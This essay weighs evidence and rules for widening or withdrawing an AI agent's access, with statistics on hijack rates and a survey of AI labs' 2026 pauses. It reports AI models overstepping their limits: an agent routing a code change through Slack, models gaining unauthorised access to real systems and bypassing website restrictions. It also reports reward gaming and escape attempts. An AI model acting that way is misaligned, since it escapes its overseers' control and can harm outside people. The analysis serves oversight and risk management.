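In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident after the upgrade, the agent found the root cause in an error trace before the human responder arrived. According to its logged reasoning, it had finished its assigned task and then considered fixing the problem itself. It had no access to the code, so it used Slack to ask another agent with access for a fix. The other agent submitted a code change, which a person reviewed before pushing it to production.

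The limits contained the new behaviour. Neither agent could change production without a human review, and the request appeared in a Slack channel that people could read. Clinton describes the new worst case as a proposed code change that includes a line from the production logs. This is only slightly worse than the original one.

The assessment did not cover the route through Slack. It classed sending a message as a minor write action, but a message to an agent that takes requests over Slack works as an instruction. The route presumably existed before the upgrade, but the older model had never used it.

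The team's answer about untrusted content also looks too confident. Production logs often record text that outsiders typed, for example in a failed request. That mattered little while the worst result was a message in a closed channel, but it matters more when the agent can start a code change.

Clinton concludes that controls work even on agents whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The case supports this, but it is only one case, and its outcome depended on another agent's review step. If that other agent had been able to change production on its own, nothing in the original assessment would have stopped it from doing so. Anthropic kept the new behaviour and made such requests a regular, human-monitored part of its incident response, but it decided this only after the agent had acted. Replaying old incidents to the new model, with tools that only recorded its actions, might have revealed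 the behaviour beforehand.

### Staged rollout as evidence

A staged rollout limits the damage from surprises like this one and produces evidence that tests can't. According to Clinton, Anthropic's default is to enable an agent for a small group, watch the logs and then expand access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Hsu and Arnesen, who found that agents behaved differently in safety tests and in real use, report that OpenAI is starting to track that gap directly.

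If about 3,000 independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, by the rule of three. The support agent receives that many emails in just over two days. A failure rate just below that limit would still mean almost 500 failures a year. The limit also depends on somebody checking every reply, and if reviewers notice only half of the failures, it rises to 0.2 per cent. Emails from the same two days are too similar to count as fully independent, and they would not include the questions that a later delivery strike or product recall would bring. Spreading the same number of checks over several weeks would be more informative.

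Clean runs are much weaker evidence about attacks than about ordinary mistakes. If 1 email in 10,000 is hostile, there is a 74 per cent chance that a sample of 3,000 contains no attack at all. In such a sample, an agent that falls for every attack would have the same clean record as one that resists them all. Even a full year's mail would contain only about 50 attacks, and none from criminals who have yet to notice the agent. The company should therefore use the rollout to measure ordinary mistakes, and pay specialists to attack the agent if it wants to know how often hijacks succeed.

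Changing models often also limits how much evidence the company can collect about each one. If it changed models every two months, each version would answer about 83,000 emails. Even if staff checked all of them and found no failures, the agent might still make up to 18 mistakes a year.

The cheapest way to gather this evidence is to have the agent draft replies to all the mail and staff check them, which costs about $3,200 a week. Letting the agent answer only a tenth of the mail would give up savings of about $35,000 a week and produce a tenth as much evidence. But the company can't learn from checked drafts how customers and attackers respond to automatic replies, so it still needs a limited stage in which the agent sends some replies itself.

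### Rules for widening and withdrawing access

The Five Eyes agencies recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or roll back its access. They don't say how much evidence is enough. The support company might write its own rules as follows, keeping the filter and the narrower access in place throughout.

| What the agent may do | Evidence needed to go further | What sends it back a step |
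|---|---|---|
| Draft replies for staff to send | 30,000 checked drafts with no wrong record, and 150 distinct attacks that all fail | – |
| Send replies that contain no customer data | Four weeks in which staff can explain every unusual action in the logs | An unauthorised promise of money, or an action nobody can explain |
| Send all replies within its permission limits | – | A confirmed hijack, a failed permission test or a filter outage |

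Widening an agent's access should take much more evidence than withdrawing it, because widening too early could lead to a large loss, while a few unnecessary weeks of checking lead to a known and modest one. The agencies also recommend restricting permissions automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly, so that the restriction doesn't have to wait for a person to respond.

Two hijacks within 12 months should end the company's acceptance of the risk. If its estimate of 0.2 hijacks a year is right, the chance of two or more in a year is only about 2 per cent, compared with 54 per cent under the cautious estimate of 1.8 a year. A single hijack wouldn't prove the company's estimate wrong, because even at 0.2 a year there is an 18 per cent chance of at least one in any year.

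Even one hijack should lead to an immediate restriction, because an attacker with an email that works can send it again. Stopping the agent completely costs about $5,500 a day in lost savings. With narrower access, the average hijack costs $105,000, so stopping the agent pays for itself only if the chance of another hijack that day is above about 5 per cent. Going back to having reviewers approve the agent's drafts costs only about $460 a day. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of hijacks, this pays for itself once the chance exceeds about 0.5 per cent. The normal daily chance is about 0.05 per cent, but a tenfold increase is plausible until the company understands how the attack worked, so returning to approved drafts is a sensible first response. Stopping the agent makes more sense while an attack is still under way.

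An organization that reopens the decision after deployment needs more than one way to restrict the agent. Clinton describes three in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. An administrator can cut off every user's connections to other systems at once, remove access from particular groups, or disable only the actions that write to one system. Clinton advises planning all three before an incident.

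Somebody also has to do the work when the agent stops. The support agent replaces almost 1,000 hours of staff time a week. If the company has let the staff who did that work go, it will hesitate to switch the agent off even when it should. Keeping enough trained staff to check drafts, about 80 hours of work a week, would at least make the intermediate step possible.

### What made AI laboratories change course in 2026

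AI developers reversed or revised several of their decisions in 2026, and they published more about their reasons than most companies do. Their risks are much larger than the support company's, but they also had to decide when new evidence was strong enough to act on.

OpenAI's August pause is the clearest case of a threshold set in advance. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, already included a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach that level, and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. When it announced this on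 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The threshold prompted the decision but doesn't seem to have determined what OpenAI should do. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. Rewriting a limit just as a model approaches it could weaken the limit, although the changes OpenAI announced in August made its safeguards stricter.

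One of those changes would suit other companies too. When OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, three teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, which is the right default when a mistake could be serious. The support agent would answer about 29 emails in 30 minutes, compared with 1,370 between daily log checks.

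Anthropic's summer pauses followed incidents during testing. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after an outside tester's environment was left open to the internet by mistake. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a further case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, which was then its standard practice but no longer is. In all these tests, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

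Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly pausing the company's own tests, and pausing higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It doesn't specify how many incidents, or how severe, would have required a pause. It is more specific about the restart. Before resuming its own tests, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, searched recent transcripts for earlier escapes, and moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Some training environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand. A company that writes a rule for withdrawing an agent's access should write the conditions for restoring it at the same time, because pressure to resume starts as soon as the agent stops.

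### What the reviews missed

In April, Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous job. This work missed testing, especially testing by outside partners, which is where the incidents happened. Anthropic also found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. A company whose triggers depend on human judgement should have a second person check some of the dismissed warnings.

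Anthropic's first search for past incidents was also incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found that case in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found no other case as severe. The January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, even though Anthropic monitors its models closely. The support company could likewise record no incidents for a year simply because nobody had looked hard enough.

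More cases emerged in October, though they were less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the impact minimal but still cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. That is a reasonable response to a near miss, because the same behaviour could do more damage on another website, and the change removed one permission without stopping all testing.

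### What the decisions cost

Neither company said how much money its pauses cost. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Anthropic gave up several weeks of some training, and its product teams stopped work on most new features during the spring effort. In February it had also discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards.

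Less visibly, cutting off the live web makes tests less like real use, so their results may be a poorer guide to how a model behaves after release. Realistic copies of websites could restore some of what Anthropic's tests lost, but someone has to build them and keep them up to date.

In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk of serious harm from models that act against their developers' intentions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gives recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating, so it chose the more cautious of two defensible ratings. Changing a rating costs almost nothing by itself. Anthropic also had no plan to release an internal model that appeared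 stronger than Mythos, which presumably cost it far more in lost sales, though it wasn't slowing development broadly.

METR's outside review of the new rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A review like this can test the reasoning behind a rating, but not whether the underlying facts are complete.

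The supplier's rating concerns catastrophic harm, not misdirected emails, so the support company can't tell from it how much its own risk has changed. It could still treat a higher rating as a reason to read the supplier's explanation and repeat its own tests. Replaying old mail and running 150 attacks would take far less time than any of the laboratories' pauses.
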